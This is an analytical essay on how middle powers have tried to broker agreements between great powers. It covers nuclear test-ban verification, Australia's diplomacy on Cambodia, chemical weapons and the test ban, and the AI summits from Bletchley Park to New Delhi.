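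Seismologists first work out where an event happened, and often how deep it was, by comparing when its waves reached several stations. Fast compression waves, called P waves, arrive first, followed by shear waves and then surface waves. Depth immediately identifies many events as earthquakes, because nobody can set off a bomb 50 kilometres underground.

The first movement of the ground is another clue to whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so every station should record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. The difference can be hard to see when the signal is weak.

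Analysts also compare the sizes of the different waves. An explosion is compact and very brief, and it produces strong P waves but weak surface waves. An earthquake involves slower movement over a larger area and usually produces much stronger surface waves for P waves of the same size. Seismologists measure both on scales where one unit means a tenfold difference in wave height. Suppose two events both measure 5.0 by their P waves, but the first measures 4.8 by its surface waves and the second measures 3.7. The second event's surface waves are 1.1 units lower, which makes them about 13 times weaker. The first event was probably an earthquake, and the second looks like an explosion.

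Opponents of a test ban suggested that a country could cheat by waiting for an earthquake and testing during it. In July 1986 von Hippel showed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, why this might not work. He had a recording, made in Norway, of an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands that overlapped with a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, whose estimated yield was a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's. The earthquake hid the test on an ordinary seismogram, but most of the earthquake's signal was at low frequencies, and the explosion appeared when seismologists filtered those out.

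A small enough test can still escape detection, and a large underground cavity can muffle a bigger one. But as detection methods improved, the largest test a government could hope to hide became smaller. Anyone who opposed a ban because it could not be fully verified then had to explain why such small tests would matter.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Reliable monitoring needs stations in many countries and common rules for sharing what they record. Experts from East and West sketched such a network at a conference in Geneva in 1958. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten sensors, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. Analysts can combine the records from such a group of sensors, called an array, to pick out a faint signal from background noise and tell which direction it came from.

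For years governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a nuclear test ban, and their scientific and political objections were hard to separate. Sweden proposed giving the technical questions to a standing group of scientists, in the hope of at least partial progress, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The Geneva disarmament committee agreed on 22 July 1976, and the resulting Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, worked until 1996. Ola Dahlman of Sweden still chaired the group at its thirty-second session, according to a Conference on Disarmament (1991) progress report.

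The group designed a system in which national observatories would record seismic events, the World Meteorological Organization's communication system would carry the data, and international centres would process it. Sweden offered to host one of the centres. The group tested the system in 1984 and again in 1991. A third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995. Svein Mykkeltveit, a Norwegian scientist, had helped organise the planning.

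These trials dealt with practical questions that diplomats could not have settled by argument, such as whether stations in different countries could send compatible data on time. They also let governments change position in small technical steps. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging "Level II" data, meaning the recorded waveforms and not just a few measurements taken from them. With the waveforms, foreign analysts could check an identification themselves.

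Norway's seismic monitoring institute, NORSAR (1996), judged seismology the most developed of the four technologies planned for verifying a complete test ban, and gave the group much of the credit. Norwegian scientists were members of the group, so they were partly assessing their own work. Still, the system had been through three trials by the time governments adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

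Both superpowers took part, which puts the group on the first level. Its work made a test ban easier to verify once they wanted one, but it did not persuade either to stop testing, and both continued for most of its first decade. American and Soviet seismologists could perhaps have designed a network on their own, but a group with a neutral chairman and members from many countries could keep working when relations between the two governments were bad. Of the efforts by smaller states in these three decades, this one probably did the most to make a later agreement possible.

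### Six leaders and a testing halt

The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania tried a more public approach. In May 1984 they jointly appealed to the nuclear powers to halt and reverse the arms race, and in January 1985 they met in New Delhi, which gave them the name "Delhi Six". In October 1985 they wrote to Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan to ask for a 12-month halt to nuclear tests. The six leaders also offered to help with verification. They wrote that third-party monitoring would give a high degree of certainty that tests had stopped, and that they intended to set up the means for it on their own territories.

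The October letter cannot have caused the Soviet halt in testing, because Gorbachev had proposed a joint halt to Reagan on 10 June and begun one alone on 6 August. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, use American and Soviet records to trace the decision to Gorbachev's wish to get stalled arms talks moving. They also see some signs that he hoped to constrain Reagan's missile-defence programme. Their account gives the six no role in the decision.

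The six may have had more influence on how long the halt lasted. In his reply to them, which the Soviet ambassador, Troyanovsky, circulated at the UN in his *Letter dated 12 November 1985 from the Permanent Representative*, Gorbachev said that any extension past the end of 1985 depended "entirely" on the United States. He was open to their verification ideas if there was agreement on a total ban. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev still extended the halt in January, May and August 1986.

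In his televised statement of 18 August 1986, Gorbachev cited the appeals of the six as one of his reasons and mentioned the declaration they had adopted at Ixtapa, Mexico, less than two weeks before. American government analysts were sceptical. In a report of 20 August, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file, they concluded that he was mainly addressing Western critics of Reagan and hoping to increase pressure on Washington. They also noticed that he was taking unusual trouble to justify the decision at home. A Soviet general had said publicly that a country which stopped testing fell behind one that continued.

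If the analysts were right about opinion at home, the six gave Gorbachev something like the political cover that Beardsley describes, because he could present an unpopular policy as a response to leaders from four continents. But leaders also quote outside support for decisions they have already made, and a speech cannot show whether Gorbachev was doing that.

An internal document from December 1986 points towards the weaker reading. In it, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), senior Soviet officials including the defence minister, proposed resuming tests after the first American explosion of 1987. The translation in the University of Maryland Digital Archive lists the Delhi Six among those Moscow should inform. The officials were thinking about how to present the decision to the six. The Soviet halt ended after the United States tested in February 1987.

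### Why Washington refused

The Reagan administration often cited verification as its reason for refusing to join Gorbachev's testing halt. Khrushchev had begun an earlier halt in 1958, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in 1961. In a letter held by the National Security Archive, Reagan recalled that the Soviets had then set off some 40 explosions in several weeks. He instead invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test.

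Third-party monitoring would have partly met this objection, but the administration had others. It was developing new weapons and wanted to test them. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had finished their own tests and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. Bidgood and Revill quote a presidential directive from that December, which said that as long as the country and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". In August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

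The United States would have continued testing even if it had been certain that the Soviet Union had stopped, so the two governments were not in an assurance problem. It tested more than 20 times during the 19 months of the Soviet halt. The information the six had offered would not have changed its decision. They exchanged letters with Reagan and thanked him for a detailed reply, but came no closer to changing US policy. When they met in Stockholm in January 1988, they were still calling for an end to tests, but now proposed that the United Nations do the monitoring.

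The initiative falls short of the scale's second level because neither superpower signed anything with the six. Their appeals to Moscow may have contributed to the third level if they helped prolong the halt, but there is little evidence that they did.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The Soviet halt was in fact monitored on site. In October 1985, the month the six made their offer, von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist advising Gorbachev, at a conference in Copenhagen. American officials had been hinting that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions, and Velikhov suggested inviting a credible third party to check.

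Von Hippel found three candidates to monitor the halt. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators from most of the world's democracies, could not monitor one that the United States had not joined. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, which quickly raised $1 million from US foundations. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado recruited the seismologists.

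By July 1986 they had portable instruments running on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. According to von Hippel, Politburo hardliners objected strongly to letting foreigners in, and Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project. Velikhov told him, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." This is Velikhov's own story, retold by von Hippel, and it may be embellished. In August, Gorbachev publicly cited the American instruments as proof that he accepted international control.

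This belongs on the third level because Moscow changed what it did. The Soviet government, which had once refused to allow more than two or three inspections a year, was letting foreigners place instruments near its main test site and getting nothing from Washington in return. The case for the fourth level is weaker, because the idea came from inside Gorbachev's circle. The third party was also not a middle power. Smaller countries contributed in less visible ways. Norwegian seismic arrays were already monitoring the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic. Two parliamentarians, Olafur Grimsson of Iceland and Relus ter Beek of the Netherlands, had taken von Hippel to Moscow in April 1986 as their technical adviser, and Velikhov agreed to invite the monitors during that trip.

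Von Hippel says the project had a "huge impact" on the US Congress, where supporters of a test ban displayed the first seismograms. The Reagan and Bush administrations did not respond. In October 1992 Congress forced a phase-out of American testing that allowed up to 15 more tests for safety and reliability. Von Hippel links the seismometers to that vote, but he took part in the project, and the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime. Some effects between the two governments came earlier. Bidgood and Revill find that Gorbachev's halt helped put testing limits back on the agenda, and in 1988 the two countries carried out a joint verification experiment. In 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions.

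Historians disagree about how much outsiders influenced Moscow. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that transnational movements were at times crucial to Soviet policy, including on nuclear testing. A review in *Physics Today* calls the argument powerful but contrasts it with the familiar explanation that the Soviet Union was going broke and Gorbachev had little choice.

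Soviet officials did recall one of the six leaders, the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Notes of a conversation with Evangelista, in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), record that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the foreign-policy adviser Georgi Arbatov both referred to Palme's importance. Before the six met, however, Palme had chaired an unofficial international commission on "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together, and Arbatov had been a member. Their tributes may reflect those years of private discussion more than the joint letters Palme signed in 1985.

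## Australia's earlier record: Cambodia, chemical weapons and the test ban

Australian ministers often cite past diplomacy when they argue for a role on AI. The Straits Times' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* reports that Foreign Minister Penny Wong, in a speech prepared for Parliament in November 2026, wrote that Australia had "helped shape the international order before, in non-proliferation", and intended to do so again. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already called for a US–China pact on AI similar to a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In a speech published by the foreign ministry as *Address to the ANU International Relations Society Conference*, another minister lists the Cambodian peace among the proofs that "middle power diplomacy is effective".

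Most of this record dates from 1985 to 1996, when Australia worked on a settlement of Cambodia's civil war, a ban on chemical weapons and a treaty against nuclear tests. The United States and China signed all three agreements, so each case reaches at least the second level of the scale. Australia's contribution to that result is harder to judge, partly because many accounts come from participants.

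### A temporary UN administration for Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, took power in Cambodia in 1975 and killed an estimated 1.7 million people, about a fifth of the population. Vietnam invaded in 1978 and installed a new government, later led by Hun Sen. Three groups fought this government: the Khmer Rouge, royalists under Prince Norodom Sihanouk, and non-communist nationalists under Son Sann. Vietnam and the Soviet Union backed Hun Sen, China backed the Khmer Rouge and Sihanouk, and the United States backed the two non-communist groups.

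France and Indonesia chaired a peace conference in Paris in July and August 1989. It failed mainly because the resistance groups and their backers wanted all four factions to share power until an election, and Hun Sen would not govern alongside the Khmer Rouge. On 24 November Gareth Evans, then Australia's foreign minister, proposed that the United Nations take a direct part in running the country until an election, so that the factions would not have to agree on how to divide the government. Evans (2011) writes in *Cambodia Then and Now* that the plan also offered China "a face-saving way of withdrawing its support" from the Khmer Rouge. Beardsley's idea of political cover usually concerns voters at home, but here the audience was the Khmer Rouge, an ally that China was about to abandon.

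Others had proposed the idea before Australia took it up. Sihanouk had raised a UN trusteeship in 1981, and Stephen Solarz, a US congressman, had outlined a version but, Evans says, could not get anyone in Washington to take it seriously. When Solarz put it to Evans, a senior diplomat who was present called it "the greatest load of poppycock". Solarz was still arguing for it in December, when The Harvard Crimson (1989) reported that he saw a UN-supervised administration with a peacekeeping force as the best solution.

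In December Michael Costello, a senior Australian foreign ministry official, held 30 meetings in 13 countries in 21 days, revising the plan as governments responded. In February 1990 an Australian technical mission spent two weeks in Cambodia, Bangkok and the Thai border area finding out how Cambodia was administered. Ten days after the mission finished, Australia brought 155 pages of working papers to a meeting of the factions and regional governments in Jakarta. The papers, later called the Red Book after the colour of their cover, set out what the UN would do in the ministries and how it would organise elections and keep voters safe. They also estimated the cost at $1.3 billion for 18 months, when the usual view was that the UN could not afford such an operation. The eventual mission cost $1.7 billion over two years.

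Pisani (1990) reported from Jakarta for Reuters, in *Cambodian Factions Focus on U.N. Role in Peace Plan*, that the factions had agreed on the first full day of the meeting that the UN should be involved. The meeting still ended without an agreed statement because the participants could not settle whether to mention preventing a return to "genocidal policies and practices".

By then the main negotiation had moved to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. They met in Paris in mid-January 1990 and agreed on 16 principles, including a larger UN role. They met twice more by mid-March, according to *'Big Five' agree on UN role in Cambodia*. In August they finished a framework, which the four factions accepted in September. The final agreements followed in Paris on 23 October 1991. Evans (2013), in *Peacekeeping Lessons Learned*, concedes that the five powers, rather than Australia,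 were "at the core of all the negotiations after early 1990".

### What the great powers had already decided

Several decisions that made peace possible came before Evans spoke. *When great powers behave* (Khan, 2022), a study by a UN mediation official, gives most weight to the thaw between Moscow and Beijing. China had made a Vietnamese withdrawal from Cambodia a condition for better relations with the Soviet Union, which was spending about $1 billion a year on Vietnam and wanted to spend less. Vietnam announced in April 1989 that it would leave. In September Washington was pressing both Moscow and Beijing to limit arms shipments to Cambodia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urges Soviets, Chinese to Cut Arms to Cambodia*, and US Secretary of State James Baker suggested that the five permanent members take up the conflict as a group.

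Evans was therefore offering a way out to governments that were already looking for one. It is less clear whether he persuaded them to choose the UN. Khan writes that the United States "fully adopted" the idea of a UN administration in the autumn of 1989, but does not say whether that was before or after 24 November. All five powers endorsed a larger UN role within eight weeks of Evans's statement, which is at least consistent with his version.

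The participants' accounts tend to favour the institutions they worked for. Richard Solomon, who led the American team, divides the talks into five phases in his book *Exiting Indochina*. Cortes (2001) notes in a review of the book that the Australian initiative is not among them, although Solomon discusses it elsewhere. Khan, citing Solomon, reports an American complaint that Evans kept announcing initiatives without coordinating them. Hédi Annabi, then a UN official, did not think the Red Book was very influential and said that he and his colleagues had written all the annexes to the final agreement. Evans says negotiators drew substantially on a full draft text that Australia circulated in November 1990. Annabi and Evans could both be right, since a negotiating draft and its later annexes are different documents.

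Both great powers changed their policies on Cambodia. In July 1990 the United States stopped supporting the resistance coalition's claim to Cambodia's UN seat and opened direct talks with Vietnam. China later ended its material support for the Khmer Rouge. But Cortes links the American decision to pressure from Congress and better relations with Moscow, and Khan attributes China's conduct mostly to its dealings with the Soviet Union and Vietnam.

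Australia has a stronger claim to have influenced the form of the settlement. Solomon, who had no reason to flatter Evans, thought the UN plan valuable as "a screen behind which" China, the Soviet Union and Vietnam could settle their differences privately. Evans had intended it for a similar purpose. The five powers would quite likely have ended their part in the war without Australia, but Australia probably helped them agree on a UN administration sooner and with a better idea of what it would involve.

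The promises that outside powers made in Paris held up better than the plans for Cambodia itself. The Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, and fewer than 200 UN civilians had to oversee the country's central ministries. Hun Sen lost the election of May 1993 but forced his way into a coalition, then took over in a coup in 1997. Critics such as the journalist John Pilger had argued that the plan would help the Khmer Rouge. The movement collapsed without foreign supplies, which Evans regards as vindication. He has been less satisfied with the political result, and called Cambodia a "fully fledged autocracy" in an interview with VOA Khmer (2021).

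### Chemical weapons

Australia's work on chemical weapons began with trade controls. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it later emerged that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients and equipment from ordinary commercial suppliers. In June 1985 Australia brought together 15 supplier countries and the European Commission to coordinate their export licensing. This Australia Group is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies the lists through its own laws.

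The United States belonged to the Australia Group from the start, while China stayed outside. The group is a poor precedent for brokering between rivals because it coordinated like-minded suppliers. However, it gave Australian officials years of practice with the chemical trade, which a treaty banning chemical weapons would also have to regulate.

In September 1989 Canberra hosted a conference of governments and chemical companies. Baker had announced the plan that March, so Australia was providing a venue for something Washington wanted. A treaty could not work well if the industry resisted it, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses and inspectors would have to enter private factories to verify a ban.

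Meanwhile the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, were negotiating with each other directly. On 23 September 1989, the day after the Canberra conference closed, they agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tons each. It never took effect, but it showed that both governments were ready to give up most of what they had. In May 1991 Bush promised to renounce chemical retaliation once a global treaty was in force, dropped the American demand to keep a small stockpile for the treaty's first years, and called for a finished text within 12 months.

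The negotiators in Geneva worked from a "rolling text", a running draft that recorded both agreed wording and disputed passages. In March 1992, with Bush's deadline approaching, Evans presented Australia's complete draft, which proposed an answer to every open question. Australia said the draft was meant to speed up the talks so that they could end that year, not to rival the rolling text. On 6 April a member of the Australian Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (1992) blamed "a certain Senator Evans and his initiative" when apologising to two American and British researchers for a late reply.

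The treatment of tear gas shows how an ally's draft could protect an American interest without looking like an American draft. Most governments that had taken a view held that the 1925 ban on chemical warfare covered riot-control chemicals, but the United States and Australia had rejected that view since the Vietnam War. Washington wanted the new treaty to exempt police use. The Australian draft contained a similar exemption and named three common agents as examples. The agreed treaty also permits tear gas for riot control, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992).

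The German chairman of the negotiations, Adolf von Wagner, later put forward his own text, and the 39 members of the Geneva conference reached agreement on 3 September 1992. Evans (1993) said in a speech the next June that the Australian strategy had "worked", and credited the skill and stamina of the country's diplomats and technical experts. The timing partly supports him, because the talks had lasted about ten years and ended less than six months after Australia's draft. But the American president had asked for a treaty by mid-1992, and the chairman would have needed a compromise text even without Australia's draft. Australia may have shortened the talks by some months, and perhaps ensured that they ended while conditions still favoured a treaty.

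Australia had less influence over ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly was still stressing the importance of having the United States and Russia among the treaty's original parties (United Nations 1996). The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect, and China ratified it the same month. Both governments accepted inspections and a duty to destroy any chemical weapons they held, which puts this case on the third level. For the United States at least, the White House made the main decisions before Evans's draft existed.

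### Taking the test ban to New York

In the nuclear test-ban talks, one objection from India blocked a text that the five declared nuclear powers were prepared to accept. When negotiations resumed in January 1996, the draft contained 1,200 brackets around disputed language, according to the Acronym Institute. Negotiators could draw on the monitoring network that the Group of Scientific Experts had spent two decades designing. An Australian ambassador, Richard Starr, led the discussions on the treaty's monitoring system.

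The Geneva conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. India blocked the test ban treaty on 20 August. Its ambassador said, in a briefing summarised by the United Nations (1996), that such measures took attention away from eliminating nuclear weapons. India also objected to a clause that required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

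Three days later Richard Butler, Australia's ambassador to the UN, announced that Australia would get round the veto by submitting the same text to the General Assembly, where governments could adopt it by a vote. Butler argued that India had a right to reject the treaty but not to stop others from having it, according to a United Nations (1996) summary of his press conference. The resolution attracted 126 sponsors. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). Bhutan, India and Libya voted against it.

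In the United Nations' *Press Conference by Australia* (1996), Butler said the vote had made it much harder for any country to violate the norm against testing. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

The manoeuvre worked because a majority could adopt the treaty without India. But Australia had to leave the text unchanged, since reopening it could have lost the nuclear powers' support. The text still required India's ratification, so India could block the treaty from entering into force. Writing that week in the left-wing newspaper Green Left, Hinman (1996) said in *Australia, US ensure weak nuclear test treaty* that the treaty was unlikely to become law.

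Thirty years on, the test ban treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China are among the 44 states that must ratify it first. Both signed on the first day, 24 September 1996, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and China has never ratified it. The two countries had also decided to stop testing before the Australian resolution. Congress forced the American halt in 1992, and China announced its own in July 1996, after a final test. Australia can reasonably claim to have rescued the text and opened it for signature that autumn, but with so many sponsors available, another government could have carried the same resolution. Australia also did not have to bring Washington and Beijing together, because both already supported the text.

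### The Canberra Commission

Butler was also the convenor of the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons, a group of 17 experts that Prime Minister Paul Keating had set up in November 1995, shortly before an election. Its report came out on 14 August 1996, nine days before Butler announced the test-ban plan. The commission argued that nuclear weapons were an intolerable threat and proposed immediate steps towards abolishing them, such as taking missiles off alert, storing warheads separately and promising never to use nuclear weapons first.

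By then Keating had lost office. His conservative successor, John Howard, thanked the members warmly, but Howard's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, had earlier viewed the project as an election stunt, according to Green Left's *Coalition feigns anti-nuclear stand*. Evans, the former minister, says in *The Canberra Commission On The Elimination Of Nuclear Weapons* that the new government presented the report at the UN in a low-key way and then did nothing to promote it, because it was nervous about the US reaction. A British MP who asked what contacts ministers had had with Australia about the report was told that the commission had "acted as an independent body" (Hansard, 1996).

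Supporters judge the report by its effect on debate, and Ungerer argued a few years later that it had underpinned much of the discussion of eliminating nuclear weapons since its release. Peace and Health Blog's *Thirty years on* (2026) says governments have implemented none of its recommendations. That is slightly too harsh, because the commission also called for an end to nuclear testing and for further US–Russian cuts, and there was progress on both, though there is little evidence linking that progress to the report. The commission does not reach the first level of the scale, because it was a panel of individuals and did not ask Washington or Beijing to negotiate.

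### The "good international citizen"

Evans called this kind of diplomacy "good international citizenship". The best-known academic treatment is Cooper, Higgott and Nossal's *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), which compares Australia and Canada. They looked at how middle powers behaved rather than at their size and wealth, and at whether they could take the initiative or only follow. Woods (1993), in a review of the book, highlights its descriptions of technical leadership, which relies on expertise, and entrepreneurial leadership, which relies on organising others. Costello's tour was entrepreneurial, while the Red Book and the chemical weapons draft were technical.

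The theory describes these efforts well but does not establish that they worked. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2017) reports the criticism that this approach emphasises states' diplomatic preferences more than their influence. Lists of Australian achievements have the same weakness. *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) lists "initiating" the Canberra Commission alongside the Cambodian settlement, although starting a commission is not comparable to ending a war. It also credits Howard's government with bringing the test-ban treaty "to conclusion", but the treaty is not in force.

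Geoff Raby, a former Australian ambassador to China, is more sceptical still. In *The return of great power relations*, he says middle powers have "oversold their achievements" and that their role has been mainly procedural, though he credits Australia and Indonesia with driving the Cambodian settlement to a successful conclusion. "Procedural" is fair for the test ban, but it understates the work on Cambodia, where the procedure was part of the solution. China could accept a UN administration more easily than a direct defeat for its client, and someone had to show that the UN could run the country.

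Australia did best when the great powers wanted an agreement, or had stopped opposing one, but a specific obstacle remained. In Cambodia the obstacle was power-sharing, in the chemical weapons talks a set of disputed clauses, and in the test-ban talks a voting rule. Australia could assign specialists to each problem for months, and forums that included both the United States and China were already working on it. The United States supported Australia's efforts or, over Cambodia, was irritated by them but did not oppose them. The Canberra Commission had plenty of expertise, but it asked the nuclear powers to accept something they did not want, and the Australian government would not press them.

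The timing also helped, because the Cold War was ending and Moscow and Washington were giving up commitments they no longer wanted to pay for. In 1989 Evans could announce a plan for Cambodia without clearing it with Washington and face only complaints. Higgott (2026), who co-wrote the 1993 study, now thinks the model was always overstated. He points out that the middle powers celebrated as examples of it were wealthy Western states that invariably supported American leadership, and that many other countries also seek compromise. He argues that the United States now has little patience with "do-gooders" and expects allies such as Australia to support its policies, not to suggest alternatives.

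## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United States and China were already taking part in the negotiations on chemical weapons and the test ban when Australia worked on them. Frontier AI had no such forum until November 2023, when Britain hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India then held summits. These four meetings are the main attempt by middle powers to bring both superpowers together on civilian AI.

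| Summit | Host | China's part | What the main text did | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Sent a vice-minister | Recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; promised joint study | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Joined the ministers' session only | Backed cooperation between AI safety institutes | Signed | Did not sign |
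| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Sent a vice-premier | Called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Almost absent | Noted voluntary schemes to spread AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

None of these texts is legally binding. Both superpowers signed the first and the last, which have little in common.

### Britain's invitation to China

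Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley Park summit over objections from allied governments and from within his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. A week before the summit, Sunak said that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. An agreement among allies alone would have covered only some of the companies whose models might cause harm.

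Britain limited China's part in the programme. Chinese officials joined the first day's discussions and endorsed the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies on a plan to test new models before release.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no joint commitment to such testing, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted China among the signatories of one and called the summit "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" partly for that reason. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The governments promised to identify shared risks, support research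 and build "respective risk-based policies", but accepted that their approaches might differ, so either superpower could have signed without changing its rules.

Each side still gained something. Washington got international backing for an agenda it was already pursuing. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government.

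China gained recognition as a country that others had to consult about frontier AI, two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to Chinese companies. The declaration also has passages on the digital divide, development and national circumstances that fit Beijing's position. Brazil, India, Kenya and other participants wanted much the same, so these passages are weak evidence of Chinese influence.

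Britain gained a reputation as a convener. Participants at a London roundtable in October 2024 described it as a global "moderator", according to a summary by the think tank Aspen Digital. They suggested that Britain look for "common cause" with China on AI safety, even though it could not compete with China in building the technology.

### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit in May 2024. China took no part in the leaders' session, which was held online, and only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session the next day, but China did not join the ministers' statement either, which 27 other countries and the EU supported. The ministers promised to work on identifying the level at which a model's risks would become severe, in time for the next summit.

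The more important text in Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit explaining how it assessed severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies set their own thresholds, and no government had the power to enforce them.

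Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul meeting, so the commitments made there did not prompt them. The commitments probably mattered more for companies without a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published one in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many signatories had complied by then, though none presented its framework at the event. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025.

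*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) treats Zhipu's signature as a sign that China's private sector remained engaged even though the Chinese government had not signed. But Zhipu does not appear to have met the deadline. The commitments changed what some American companies published, but there is less evidence that they changed anything in China.

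### Why the United States refused in Paris

The French government invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to its summit, whereas Britain had limited attendance at Bletchley to about 100. France also announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments, according to CSIS. DFRLab titled its 2025 account of the summit *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*. The ministers' promise on severe risks was no longer on the agenda. The signatories agreed instead to launch a platform for public-interest AI, study AI's effects on jobs and do more about its environmental impact.

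China signed the Paris declaration along with about 60 other countries. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit China would work with others on security and share its achievements in AI. In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) credits France and India with securing China's signature, but China had little to object to in a text about open and inclusive AI.

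American officials reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance gave broader reasons in his speech, saying that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also criticised European technology laws and warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes, an apparent reference to China.

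The change of president explains much of this. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and revoked Biden's executive order on his first day. France could perhaps have persuaded the United States to sign by removing the disputed phrases, but it had no obvious way to revive American interest in joint work on safety.

Britain also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes Downing Street's denial that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Whatever its reason, Britain had founded the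 summits and then declined to sign the third one's declaration, and Beijing could see that it had refused alongside the United States.

### What changed in New Delhi

A year later India obtained signatures from the United States, China and Britain. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

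The New Delhi declaration is about access to AI, skills, scientific research and economic growth. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley, governments had written that understanding the risks of frontier AI was "especially urgent". The closest sentence in the New Delhi text says that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". India also left out the words "inclusive" and "diversity" and added a promise to respect national sovereignty.

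American policy had hardly moved. Speaking for the White House, Kratsios (2026) told delegates in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the change in the summits' titles from safety to action to impact, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. Much of his speech promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the American endorsement of the summit declaration that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. That seems right, but the endorsement is weak evidence for it because the declaration required so little.

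The United States refused one text and then signed another drafted by India, a middle power. Ireland's resolution of 1961 followed the same pattern, but it kept the central exchange of Aiken's original plan. India's text had no comparable commitment left in it, so India's success is weaker evidence of a broker's influence than it first appears.

China's signature is even harder to credit to the summit itself. TIME described China, India's strategic rival, as "all but absent", and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) notes that the event overlapped with Chinese New Year. The full declaration came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune (2026), after most of the public events had finished. China therefore reached the second level of the scale, signing, but barely reached the first.

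### The International AI Safety Report

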